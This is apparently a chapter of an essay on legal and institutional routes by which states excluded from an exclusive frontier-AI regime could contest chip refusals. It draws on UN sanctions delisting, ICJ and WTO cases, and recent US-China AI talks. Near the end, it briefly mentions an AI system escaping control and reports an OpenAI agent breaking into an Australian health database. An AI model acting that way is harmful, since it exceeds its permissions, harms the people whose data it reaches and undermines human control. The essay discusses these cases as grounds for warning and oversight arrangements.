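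Anyone on the sanctions list can apply for removal without a lawyer or a set form, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *For Future Petitioners*. The ombudsperson asks governments for information, questions the petitioner and reports on whether the listing now has a reasonable and credible basis. The process for Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman, began on 28 December 2023. The ombudsperson presented his report to the sanctions committee on 23 December 2024, and Dumont came off the list exactly 60 days later, on 21 February 2025, which fits a removal by default. In three recent cases where the committee kept a name on the list, it recorded the refusal on the day it heard the report.

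The office had accepted 112 petitions by 28 March 2025 (Malanjum, 2025, *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur*). Of the 105 completed cases, the committee granted 72 and refused 33, and it removed 67 people and 28 organisations from its list as a result. The success rate has fallen since the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2019) counted 57 successes in the first 74 cases, or 77 per cent. Comparing the 2025 totals with those of the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2021) shows that only 7 of the 17 cases decided in between succeeded. People with the strongest cases may have applied first, so the lower rate doesn't prove that the reviewers have become stricter.

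### Why the Council gave way

The Council needed European governments to freeze money in European banks, and those governments had to obey their own courts. If judges had kept annulling the freezes, the sanctions would have lost much of their effect. A Canadian judge also condemned the listing procedure in 2009, and Britain's Supreme Court struck down part of the British rules in January 2010. The Council took note of legal challenges to the sanctions in Resolution 1904.

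Diplomatic pressure also played a part. World leaders had called for fair procedures at the 2005 UN summit, and a group of like-minded states, including Switzerland and Sweden, kept proposing reforms. Before the 2008 judgment, these efforts had produced the focal point and a promise of published reasons, but no independent reviewer. The timing suggests that the courts led the Council to create one, while the diplomats had a design ready. Under the constraint test, the Council's reforms of 2009 and 2011 count as changes of procedure, and the later removals count as changes of conduct.

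The UN Security Council conceded no more than it had to. In 2011 it moved the Taliban to a separate sanctions list, and those on that list can't use the ombudsperson. People under most other UN sanctions still have only the focal point for delisting.

The winners were also people and organisations, not excluded states. Kadi had assets in Europe and lawyers who could sue there. The ombudsperson's office does not let governments file for their citizens either; petitioners must apply for themselves (Malanjum 2024, *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson*). A government that matters to the permanent members has a quicker way to get its officials delisted. In 2025 the Council itself removed Syria's transitional president and interior minister from the sanctions list (Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*), and Council members welcomed the help this would give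 the Syrian economy.

An excluded state that wants to repeat Kadi's success against an AI club should look for a court in a country the club cannot do without. The Netherlands is a candidate because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every producer of advanced chips needs, and a Dutch exporter can challenge a licence refusal in court. American law, by contrast, exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. The excluded state would still need a company willing to sue, which may prefer to stay on good terms with its government.

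### The office since 2024

Under a June 2024 resolution, petitioners receive the ombudsperson's report with only the security-sensitive parts blacked out. They previously received a summary. The resolution also extended the office's mandate to June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

The reviewer's independence is less secure. European Sanctions' *New UN ISIL & Al-Qaida sanctions Ombudsperson appointed* (2022) reports that Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, became ombudsperson in January 2022. He worked as a consultant whose contract depended on the UN's budget. When the UN ran short of cash, he had to cancel interviews with a petitioner and a character witness, and could travel only after the committee allowed two extra months. Slow translation delayed other decisions. In 2024 he complained that the office still lacked full autonomy, and in March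 2025 he resigned, effective that October. There was no deputy to take over, and the post had already been vacant for nearly a year after an earlier ombudsperson left in 2017.

Governments can also ignore the ombudsperson's questions. In two cases that ended in mid-2024, Malanjum got no reply from seven of the states he had asked. The ombudsperson considers only whether a listing is justified at the time of the review, so a petitioner can get his money back without anyone ruling that the committee was wrong to freeze it.

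### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank's board created the Inspection Panel in 1993, after people protested against a dam the Bank was funding on India's Narmada river and the US Congress threatened to withhold money. Again, outsiders won a complaint procedure when someone the institution depended on took up their complaint.

| Part | Terrorism-list ombudsperson | Inspection Panel |
|---|---|---|
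| Standing | Any listed person or organisation | Two or more people in the borrowing country who fear harm from a Bank project |
| Reasons | The report, with sensitive parts blacked out | A public report on whether the Bank broke its own policies |
| Reviewer | One official, dependent on the UN's budget | Three members with single five-year terms |
| Time limit | Deadlines for each stage; recent cases took 12 to 14 months | Bank managers have six weeks to respond to the findings |
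| Effect | Removal by default after 60 days | The Bank's board decides what to do |

Complainants must first take their problem to the Bank's staff. The panel then recommends whether to investigate, and the board must approve any investigation. The panel cannot judge the borrowing government, stop a project or award compensation. If it finds a breach, the managers propose remedies, and the board accepts or changes them.

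Some complaints have still had large effects. The panel's first case, in 1994, concerned the planned Arun III dam in Nepal. The panel found that the Bank had not followed its own policies, and the Bank's new president withdrew from the project in 1995, though critics had also warned that Nepal could not afford the dam. After Ugandans complained that workers on a Bank-funded road had sexually abused local girls, the Bank cancelled the road's funding in 2015 and later tightened its safeguards for other projects.

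A case from China shows that a complaint to the World Bank's Inspection Panel can change the Bank's conduct but do little to restrain a powerful state. China wanted a loan for a scheme that would move about 58,000 farmers into an area that Tibetans and Mongols considered theirs. The panel reported serious breaches of Bank policy in 2000, and the board would not approve the loan without further review. China did not need the money badly enough to accept the Bank's rules, so it withdrew its request and said it would pay for the work itself.

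### Reviewing the refusal of 20,000 chips

An AI treaty could borrow the ombudsperson's default rule and the panel's longer terms, and give states standing. In the port's case, the treaty would begin with published criteria. A buyer would have to name the data centre, its owner and its use, let the secretariat count the chips, and have no confirmed case of passing chips to a banned user in the past three years. The club could refuse only if it had a reasonable and credible basis for thinking the buyer failed one of these conditions.

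The club refuses on 1 March and must give its reasons by 15 March. It writes that the company due to run the data centre resold 2,000 chips to a banned buyer the year before. The port's government has until 14 April to ask for a review. It replies that the company has since changed owners and that the government will accept cameras in the building.

Three reviewers from a standing list take the case. Excluded states nominate half of the list, and no reviewer may be a national of the port's country or of a club member. Each reviewer serves a single term, and the club must set aside their full salary at the start so that funding is not in doubt later. The reviewers have until 13 July to report. If they find no current basis for the refusal, it ends on 12 August unless all five members vote to keep it.

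That takes 164 days from refusal to result. The terrorism list's review takes 12 to 14 months, which would be too slow if competitors match a restricted model within a year, as Anthropic expected, because a government that won its review could by then buy a comparable model elsewhere.

The hospitals may not be able to wait even 164 days. The reviewers could therefore grant interim relief within ten days if delay would cause serious harm, the risk is low and the club can undo the step. The club could not undo a shipment of chips, but it could undo giving the hospitals access to a defensive model that runs in a member's data centre, because the member can switch off that access if the port's government loses.

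Every refusal should also expire after a year unless the club makes a new decision and explains it. The EU already puts end dates on most of its sanctions, and its governments must agree to renew them. Officials may renew a refusal out of habit, so the club should have to show why the old reasons still hold. If the port's government has installed the cameras and no chips have gone missing for a year, the fact that the company once resold chips is a much weaker reason to refuse.

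Even a complete victory would only lift the club's ban. A member whose company wants the order could then approve the sale, but no member would have to. The reviewers would also apply the treaty's rules without judging whether five states should have a monopoly on frontier AI. That could be decided only when the treaty came up for renewal.

### Evidence that reviewers can't see

State A may say that it can't show three foreigners its proof about the resold chips because the proof comes from a spy. Some governments do show secret files to an international reviewer. By March 2025, the ombudsperson had 22 standing agreements or arrangements for access to classified information, though most UN members had none.

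In its 2013 judgment, the Court of Justice held that judges may keep evidence from the person concerned when security requires it, but if the authorities refuse to show it to the judges too, the judges must decide on the evidence they have. Under the same rule, A would have to disclose its file for its refusal to stand.

The rule is riskier for chips than for bank accounts, because the UN can put a person back on its sanctions list, but the club can't easily recover 20,000 chips from a government that has hidden them. If A formally states that it has evidence it can't share, the reviewers could extend the refusal once, for 90 days, while A looks for evidence it can show. They could also approve the sale in batches and release each one only after the chips in the previous batch have been accounted for, which would reduce the risk of diversion whether or not the spy was right.

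The port's government also needs enough detail to answer the accusation. One accusation against Kadi was that companies he owned in Albania had passed money to extremists. The judges found it too vague to rebut because it lacked the companies' names and the dates of the payments. The club could tell the port's government the company's name, the month of the resale and the number of chips without revealing who reported it. If only one person could have known those three facts, the reviewers might let A withhold the month.

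## Legal disputes between weak and powerful states

If state A had never agreed to let reviewers examine its decisions, the port's government could still try to take A to court. Kadi won because EU judges already had power over EU regulations, but no court has that kind of power over every government. A state that wants to sue another first needs a court with jurisdiction over that state. Even if a weak state then wins its case, it can still get nothing if the loser refuses to comply and no one can penalize it.

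### Consent and enforcement at the World Court

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the UN's main court. It decides disputes only between states, and only if both have consented. They can agree to submit a particular dispute, or they may already have signed a treaty that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court. A state can also make a general declaration accepting lawsuits from any other state that has done the same. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) counts 74 states with such declarations. Britain is the only permanent Security Council member among them, and its declaration, like many others, contains exceptions.

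When the General Assembly, the Security Council or another authorised UN body puts a legal question to the Court, the judges can give an advisory opinion without the consent of the state whose conduct is at issue, but the opinion isn't normally binding.

A judgment between two states binds them both. If the loser disobeys, the UN Charter allows the winner to go to the Security Council, which may decide on measures to enforce the judgment. Garay and colleagues report that the Council has never decided on such measures. A permanent member can veto measures against itself or an ally, so judgments are hardest to enforce against the states that are also hardest to sue.

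### Nicaragua's mined harbours

In the early 1980s the United States armed and paid the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and US agents mined Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice on 9 April 1984. Three days earlier, the United States had announced that its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American states. But it had promised in its 1946 declaration to give six months' notice of any withdrawal, and the judges held it to that promise. They also accepted Nicaragua's own 1929 declaration recognising the Court's jurisdiction, although Nicaragua had apparently never completed it. That part of the ruling was contentious, but 15 of the 16 judges found some basis for jurisdiction.

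The United States then refused to take part in the rest of the case and withdrew its general consent to the Court's jurisdiction, this time with six months' notice. The Court ruled on 27 June 1986, and its communiqué from that day, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), lists the votes. The judges held by 12 to 3 that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua and used force against it, and that it owed reparations. They also found, by 14 to 1, that it had committed a further breach by not telling anyone where the mines were. The port's government could cite this last finding against A, which also put something dangerous near a harbour without warning, though A would reply that the United States had laid its mines on purpose.

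The United States did not comply with the judgment. Congress approved another $100 million for the contras later that year, and on 31 July the United States vetoed a Security Council draft on the judgment. The UN Security Council's *Excerpts from Verbatim Records Discussing I.C.J. Judgment in Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) records 11 votes in favour, with France, Thailand and Britain abstaining. Security Council Report's *S/18428* records a second vetoed draft, which called for full and immediate compliance. The General Assembly took up the matter, although vetoes did not yet trigger an automatic debate there. The UN General Assembly's *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986), a resolution on the need for immediate compliance, passed by 94 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions.

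The Court never set the amount of reparations. Nicaraguans elected a government friendlier to Washington in 1990, and the new government dropped the case the following year while seeking American aid. Congress had stopped military aid to the contras in 1988, but the Iran–Contra scandal and a regional peace plan explain that decision better than the judgment does. The Senate had also condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12, but it did so the day after Nicaragua filed its case, long before the Court ruled.

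### The Philippines and the South China Sea

China claims most of the South China Sea, including waters close to the Philippines. Although China has not accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction, both countries have joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which provides for compulsory arbitration. But China has excluded disputes over maritime boundaries from arbitration, as the convention allows, and the convention doesn't cover who owns an island.

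Hioureas (2026), in *Small Nations and the Role of International Law*, explains how the Philippines got around both obstacles. She was one of the country's lawyers, so her account is not neutral. The Philippines asked what rights the reefs and rocks could give to any owner, rather than who owned them. Under the convention, an island that can support human life can give its owner economic rights up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. A rock that cannot support human life gives only a 12-mile territorial sea, and a reef that is under water at high tide generally gives nothing. If none of the disputed features was a full island, China had no 200-mile zone there to overlap with the Philippine one, and the tribunal did not have to draw a boundary.

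On 12 July 2016, five arbitrators ruled unanimously in the Philippines' case against China over the South China Sea. They rejected China's claim to historic rights over the area's resources and found that its island-building had unlawfully damaged coral reefs. China had refused to take part, but under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a party's absence does not stop a case. China called the award "null and void" and kept its artificial islands, including the one at Mischief Reef, which lies in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone.

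The convention has no body that can enforce such an award, and the Philippines soon stopped pressing its case. Rodrigo Duterte, who became president two weeks before the ruling, set it aside while he sought Chinese investment. Chinese ships let Filipino fishers return to Scarborough Shoal after he visited Beijing that October, which looks more like the result of a bargain than of the award. The access did not last. Webb's *Patience and Perseverance* describes a 300-metre floating barrier that Filipino coastguards found and cut at the shoal in 2023.

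### Mauritius's four steps towards Chagos

Britain separated the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. Britain then expelled the inhabitants to make room for an American base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. Mauritius could not sue at the ICJ because Britain's declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction excluded disputes with Commonwealth countries. When Mauritius considered leaving the Commonwealth to get around this, Britain extended the exclusion to former members.

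Mauritius therefore broke the dispute into questions that different courts could answer. Hioureas, who also represented Mauritius, sets out the order:

1. In 2010 it challenged a marine reserve that Britain had declared around the islands. Arbitrators under the law of the sea convention found the reserve unlawful in 2015, but couldn't decide who owned the islands.
2. In 2017 it persuaded the General Assembly to ask the ICJ whether Britain had lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius. The Assembly voted 94 to 15 to ask, with 65 abstentions. In February 2019 the Court answered, by 13 votes to 1, that Britain had not and must end its administration as rapidly as possible.
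3. That May the Assembly demanded that Britain leave within six months, by 116 votes to 6, with 56 abstentions.
4. Mauritius then asked the law of the sea tribunal to draw its maritime boundary with the Maldives. The two countries' waters overlap only if Chagos belongs to Mauritius. In 2021 the tribunal relied on the ICJ's opinion and treated the islands as Mauritian.

Britain ignored the Assembly's deadline, but opened talks in 2022 and signed a treaty on 22 May 2025. The treaty gives Mauritius sovereignty over the whole archipelago, while Britain keeps control of Diego Garcia for at least 99 years and pays Mauritius an average of £101 million a year. The treaty still needed legislation in Britain. In January 2026 President Trump, whose government had earlier welcomed the deal, called it "an act of great stupidity", and British ministers postponed the bill. By the spring, Britain had still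 not handed over the islands.

### The Marshall Islands' lost cases

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states, accusing them of failing to negotiate disarmament. Six of them, including the United States, Russia and China, had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction and did not agree to appear. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not give the Court jurisdiction either, because it has no clause that sends disputes there.

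Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, and the judges dismissed all three on 5 October 2016 without discussing disarmament. They held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, because it had not made its objections clear enough for these governments to know of them. The vote was 9 to 7 in the Indian and Pakistani cases and 8 to 8 in the British case, where the president of the Court broke the tie.

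The defeat also left later claimants worse off. In February 2017 Britain changed its declaration to exclude cases about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty take part. Before suing, the port's government could send A a formal note naming the rule and the breach, which would avoid the first mistake. It could do little to stop A from withdrawing its consent afterwards, unless the AI treaty contained a court clause that parties could cancel only by leaving the treaty.

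### How often losing states comply

Studies of compliance are more encouraging than these cases. Constanze Schulte's 2004 book found that states had openly defied ICJ judgments only a few times. Llamzon's *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2007) examined final judgments given after the Nicaragua case and found substantial, though imperfect, compliance with almost all of them.

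Some stronger states have given up territory to weaker neighbours after losing in court. In 1994 the International Court of Justice awarded all of the Aouzou Strip to Chad. Libya at first rejected the ruling and reportedly sent more soldiers, but withdrew them within four months while UN observers monitored the withdrawal. In 2002 the Court awarded the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, and in 2006 Nigeria agreed on how to hand it over, after mediation by the UN Secretary-General. These judgments changed how the stronger states acted, though Chad and Cameroon both had outside help and Chad had already defeated Libya in 1987.

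Garay and colleagues cite the finding in Paulson's *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987* (2004) that full compliance fell from 80 per cent of decisions before 1987 to 60 per cent afterwards. These figures are less certain than they look. Paulson covered 14 judgments, so one judgment moves the later rate by about seven percentage points. He also assumed that the loser had complied if there was little information and nobody had complained.

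Webb looked at 20 more recent judgments. She counts five with full compliance, four with partial compliance, four with none and five that imposed no duty, which leaves two unclassified. States therefore complied fully with 5 of the 13 classified judgments that imposed a duty, or 38 per cent. Her main argument is that compliance takes time, so it may improve for some of the other eight. She also finds that losing states complied with 14 of 15 final decisions under the law of the sea convention, all except the South China Sea award. Many of those 14 decisions were on narrow technical questions.

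States obey the Court's interim orders less often than its final judgments. These orders are meant to prevent irreparable harm before a final judgment, so a government would want one if a dangerous AI system were still running. Garay and colleagues cite an estimate that states comply with about half of them. In March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia refused.

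Even a government that wants to comply with a ruling may be unable to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice told the United States to reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom police had not informed of their right to consular help. President Bush ordered state courts to comply, but the US Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the power to do so, and Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, in 2008. By then the United States had withdrawn from the agreement that had let Mexico sue.

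### Cases that never reach a judge

Powerful states can comply with most judgments against them while weak states still get very little justice, because the disputes that reach judgment are not a random sample. Governments tend to keep disputes out of court when they would find losing unacceptable. Suppose weak states have 100 disputes with powerful ones. The powerful state has consented to a court's jurisdiction in 20 of them, loses 12 of those, and complies with 9 of the judgments against it. The compliance rate is 75 per cent, but only 9 per cent of the disputes ended with the powerful state obeying a court.

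Llamzon's study partly answers this worry. He found that how the Court obtained jurisdiction was a poor predictor of compliance, so a government that fought to keep a case out of court may still obey the ruling. But his study could not include states that had given no consent, and frontier AI is the sort of subject on which governments would withhold consent.

Garay and colleagues propose a way to deter states from ignoring ICJ decisions. They argue that a state owes compliance to all other states, not just to the winner, because everyone has an interest in courts that can replace war. Any state could then lawfully take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade commitment, against a state that ignored a ruling. Forty governments could, for example, act against A if it disobeyed a judgment won by the port's government. The proposal is not settled law, and it would help a weak state only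 after that state had established the court's jurisdiction and won. The forty governments would also have to be willing to act, and 47 states abstained in 1986 when the UN General Assembly merely asked the United States to obey a ruling.

### The legitimacy penalty

Small states may have good reason to sue a powerful state even if they expect it to ignore the ruling. The legal scholar Douglas Guilfoyle argues that litigation can impose a "legitimacy penalty" on the powerful state. The small state presents its opponent's conduct as an attack on values that all states share, which wins it supporters and makes that conduct harder to defend. Guilfoyle uses Chagos as a case study and concludes that this strategy works best when the legal argument also appeals to the interests of the wider community.

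The Chagos dispute fits the argument well. Mauritius turned a quarrel over remote islands into a question of decolonisation, on which most UN members have strong views, and support for Britain in the General Assembly fell from 15 votes to 6. Britain also faced a practical penalty in 2021, when the UN's postal agency stopped recognising the stamps it issued for the islands. British ministers later defended the treaty by saying a binding judgment could threaten the running of the base.

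That defence also shows how limited the penalty was. Britain wanted a secure base more than it wanted the islands, and the treaty let it keep the base for a century. Opponents in London argued that no court could have forced Britain to leave. Mauritius probably would not have got the treaty without its legal victories, since Britain had refused to discuss sovereignty for decades, but it secured the treaty by letting Britain keep the base.

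The South China Sea award has imposed a smaller penalty on China. More governments call the award binding now than in 2016, and in 2020 the United States largely aligned its position on China's claims with it. The Philippines can cite the award as a clear statement of its rights whenever a Chinese ship blocks a Filipino one. But China has kept all of its artificial islands.

Several differences could explain the contrast. Britain has a free press and an opposition, and it seeks votes from African governments at the UN. China cares more about these waters than Britain did about most of Chagos, and it can limit criticism at home. Mauritius also pursued its claim under successive governments, while Duterte dismissed the award as a piece of paper. Other states have little reason to keep criticising a powerful country once the claimant has stopped.

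A case from the 1970s suggests that legal action can influence a nuclear power. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. France did not appear, ignored an interim order to stop and withdrew its general consent to the court's jurisdiction. But in 1974 it announced that it would test only underground, and the court closed the case because it considered this public promise legally binding. France gave up the method of testing that harmed its neighbours but kept its nuclear weapons. Protests across the region and France's progress with underground testing also contributed to the change.

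An advisory opinion may be the most promising legal route for the port's government, because A cannot block it by refusing consent. Excluded states could use their large majority in the General Assembly to ask whether a state must promptly warn others when an AI system under its jurisdiction escapes control and threatens them. That question concerns every country with a port, a hospital or a power grid, whereas a question about A's monopoly on frontier AI would look more like a complaint from its competitors.

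### Retaliation by small economies

The WTO removed the first hurdle when it opened in 1995, because every member accepts its dispute procedure by joining. A panel's ruling takes effect unless the loser appeals or all members, including the winner, agree to reject it. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner may retaliate by suspending its own trade commitments, up to the value of the trade that WTO arbitrators find it has lost.

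| Case | What broke the rules | Retaliation allowed per year | What the loser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigua against the United States | Restrictions on foreign online betting | $21 million, set in 2007 | Kept the restrictions and withdrew its promise to open the market |
| Ecuador against the European Union | Import rules for bananas | $201.6 million, set in 2000 | Agreed to change the rules in 2001, then to cut the tariff in 2009 |
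| Brazil against the United States | Cotton subsidies and export credit guarantees | About $829 million for 2010, by Brazil's calculation | Changed the guarantees, paid Brazil's cotton industry and settled in 2014 |

The same dollar limit on retaliation has different effects on small and large economies. The arbitrators in the banana case noted that Ecuador's economy was worth $20 billion in 1998 and the EU's $7,996 billion. The permitted retaliation of $201.6 million was therefore about 1 per cent of Ecuador's economy and 0.0025 per cent of the EU's.

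Tariffs also hurt the country that imposes them. Suppose the port's country has an economy of $2 billion and buys $200 million of goods from A each year. It imposes a 100 per cent tariff, and purchases fall by half. Buyers pay an extra $100 million on the goods they still import, but their own government collects that money. The country's loss comes from the purchases that buyers give up. If demand falls in a straight line as prices rise, this loss is about $50 million, or 2.5 per cent of the economy. A's companies lose $100 million in sales but can probably sell most of the goods elsewhere. If they fail to resell a tenth, A loses $10 million in sales, or 0.00005 per cent of a $20 trillion economy.

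Antigua supported the same point with figures. It bought about $180 million a year from the United States, less than 0.02 per cent of American exports, so even a complete boycott would hardly have affected the American economy. The arbitrators therefore let both Antigua and Ecuador suspend some of their duties to protect intellectual property. Unlike a tariff, copying a film or a piece of software lowers its price for local people, and it hurts industries that have influence over their own governments.

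Neither country used this right. Ecuador reached an agreement with the EU in 2001, but the United States had also won a banana case and was already imposing tariffs on $191 million of European goods a year, which probably mattered more to the EU. Antigua had claimed $3.4 billion a year. It considered a website that would sell American films and music without paying the owners, and the United States warned that "government-authorized piracy" would ruin the chances of a settlement. A small country that copies films can't export the copies to places where the owners still have rights, and it may deter investors.

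Suspending intellectual property rights would be even less useful against an AI club. Companies protect their best models mainly by keeping the weights secret, so a government without the weights could not copy a model even if it had legal permission.

Brazil was in a better position because it was a large market for American goods. In March 2010 it published a list of 102 products that would face higher tariffs from April, and it was preparing to suspend patents. Days before the tariffs were due, the United States offered to pay $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers and to change its export guarantees. It paid another $300 million in 2014 to end the case. This counts as changed conduct under the constraint test, although for several years the payments allowed the United States to keep subsidising its own farmers.

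In 2002 Mexico proposed letting a WTO member that won a dispute transfer its right to retaliate to another member. Antigua might then have sold Brazil its right to retaliate, worth $21 million a year, but WTO members did not adopt the proposal. An AI treaty could instead require each privileged state to leave a deposit with the secretariat, which would pay compensation from it after a judgment. The port's government would then not need to threaten A with tariffs.

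The WTO's procedure has since broken down. Its Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal, but it has had too few since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments, which it did because it thought the body had exceeded its powers. A ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so the losing party can now block a ruling by appealing it. More than fifty WTO members, including the EU, China and Brazil but not the United States, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves.

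### The security exception and AI chips

Trade rules generally forbid governments from restricting exports, but to protect what it calls its essential security interests, a state can depart from its obligations under a security exception. In the main WTO agreement on goods, the exception covers action that a member "considers necessary" to protect those interests in certain situations, including war or another emergency in international relations, and trade in goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment.

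The United States reads "considers necessary" to mean that each government judges for itself and that a panel has nothing to review. WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel held that it could review whether an emergency existed and whether the measure was plausibly connected to it. It then accepted Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russian territory. In 2022 another panel ruled that American tariffs on steel and aluminium did not qualify, because relations with the countries concerned did not amount to an emergency. The United States rejected the ruling, kept the tariffs and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members.

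The wording of a security exception can affect whether a court reviews a state's use of it. The treaty of friendship between Nicaragua and the United States allowed measures "necessary" to protect security but did not say who should decide what was necessary. The ICJ therefore decided for itself in 1986, and held that neither the mining of Nicaragua's ports nor the American trade embargo had been necessary.

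In December 2022 China requested WTO consultations, the first stage of a dispute, over the American chip export controls. The United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to discuss national security. No panel has ruled on the complaint. China may have seen little point in winning a case that the United States could stall indefinitely by appealing, and it may not want a precedent against its own export controls. China got further by bargaining. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which chip makers and many other industries need, and within weeks each side had suspended some of its newest restrictions for a year.

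Brazil or Malaysia would have a stronger legal argument than China against the American chip rule of November 2026. Neither is a military rival of the United States, so the US government would find it hard to claim an emergency in its relations with them. It would probably argue instead that chips sold there end up supplying the Chinese military, which is a serious argument if it can show evidence. It could also avoid being bound by a ruling against it by appealing.

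An AI treaty could leave out the word "considers", so that judges could decide whether a security measure was necessary. Privileged states would resist this, since few governments would let foreign judges overrule them on a threat they believed to be real. They might more readily accept a rule that requires them to compensate those harmed when they use the exception. If A cut off chips to the port's hospitals for security reasons, the ban would stand and no judge would have to assess the threat. But after 90 days A would have to give the hospitals equivalent computing power from a data centre it controlled, or the secretariat would pay for it out of A's deposit. A could still protect itself against a real danger, and it would have a reason to lift the ban when the danger had passed.

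## What current AI arrangements and proposals offer outsiders

The AI arrangements closest to an exclusive regime, including Pax Silica (the US-led coalition on AI supply chains) and the dialogue between the United States and China, have no court, compensation deposit or independent reviewer. The UN has set up two bodies that any country can use, and an American research institute has drafted a full treaty. An excluded state can ask what each of these publishes, who may attend, who inspects, who may object and how a state joins.

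### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. According to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended the launch without signing the founding declaration. Within a year the Emirates had become a participant, and on 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

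The signatories promise to work together to protect the sensitive technologies that AI supply chains need and critical infrastructure such as power systems, communications and ports. They also plan working groups. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the State Department's announcement, lists five proposed subjects for these groups, including supply chains and security. The announcement mentions no inspections or complaints procedure, and it gives no criteria for joining that a country such as Brazil or Kenya could try to meet.

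Some companies had better access than outside governments. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the Emirati delegate discussed the security of AI models with the president of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, at the signing retreat. Membership in Pax Silica doesn't guarantee access to chips. On the day Singapore signed, the US Commerce Department released a rule adding it to the countries whose chip imports need an American licence.

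The declaration does not name China, but it defines sensitive technologies by the advantage that "hostile actors" would gain from acquiring them, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI a shared asset of humanity and objected to "forming exclusive groupings". The State Department had said at the launch that it did not mean to isolate any one country (VOA, 2026).

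Mao's objection is partly fair, because the signatories are agreeing on what to keep from others without first hearing from them. But China is a poor spokesman for excluded states in general, because it belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and has helped to keep India out.

### What the two powers agreed in Shenzhen

In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). He kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Five days later the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"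 dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

The channel was still not working in mid-November, when VOA relayed a Reuters report that the two governments mostly relied on direct contact between senior officials. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

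The Chinese account was more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

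Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details. When NBC asked what these would involve, he replied that the two leaders had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The same article describes a written declaration that Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia adopted on strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and UN reform.

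Excluded states therefore have no equivalent of Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a written promise they can cite because it binds all five nuclear-weapon states. If a Chinese or American weapon acted without human approval, either government could deny having accepted Bessent's wording.

Trump described the guardrails as a matter for "the two of us". If he is right, China objects to exclusive groupings but accepts one limited to itself and the United States. The incident channel also connects only these two governments. If another agent broke into an Australian health database, as one of OpenAI's did in June, the channel could carry a warning to Beijing but not to Canberra. The two governments could fix this with little effort by promising to send the same notice to any state whose systems an agent has entered.

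### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may come from one country. They must publish an annual summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, without prescribing policy. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days for all UN members, as well as companies, researchers and campaigners. It ends with a summary by its co-chairs. The Assembly planned the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI.

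Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can require information from a government or a company. Since the panel reviews existing research, it depends on what OpenAI or the Chinese authorities choose to release. It could write to state A about the port accident, but A could ignore the letter. At the Dialogue, the port's government could at least raise the matter in front of every other country.

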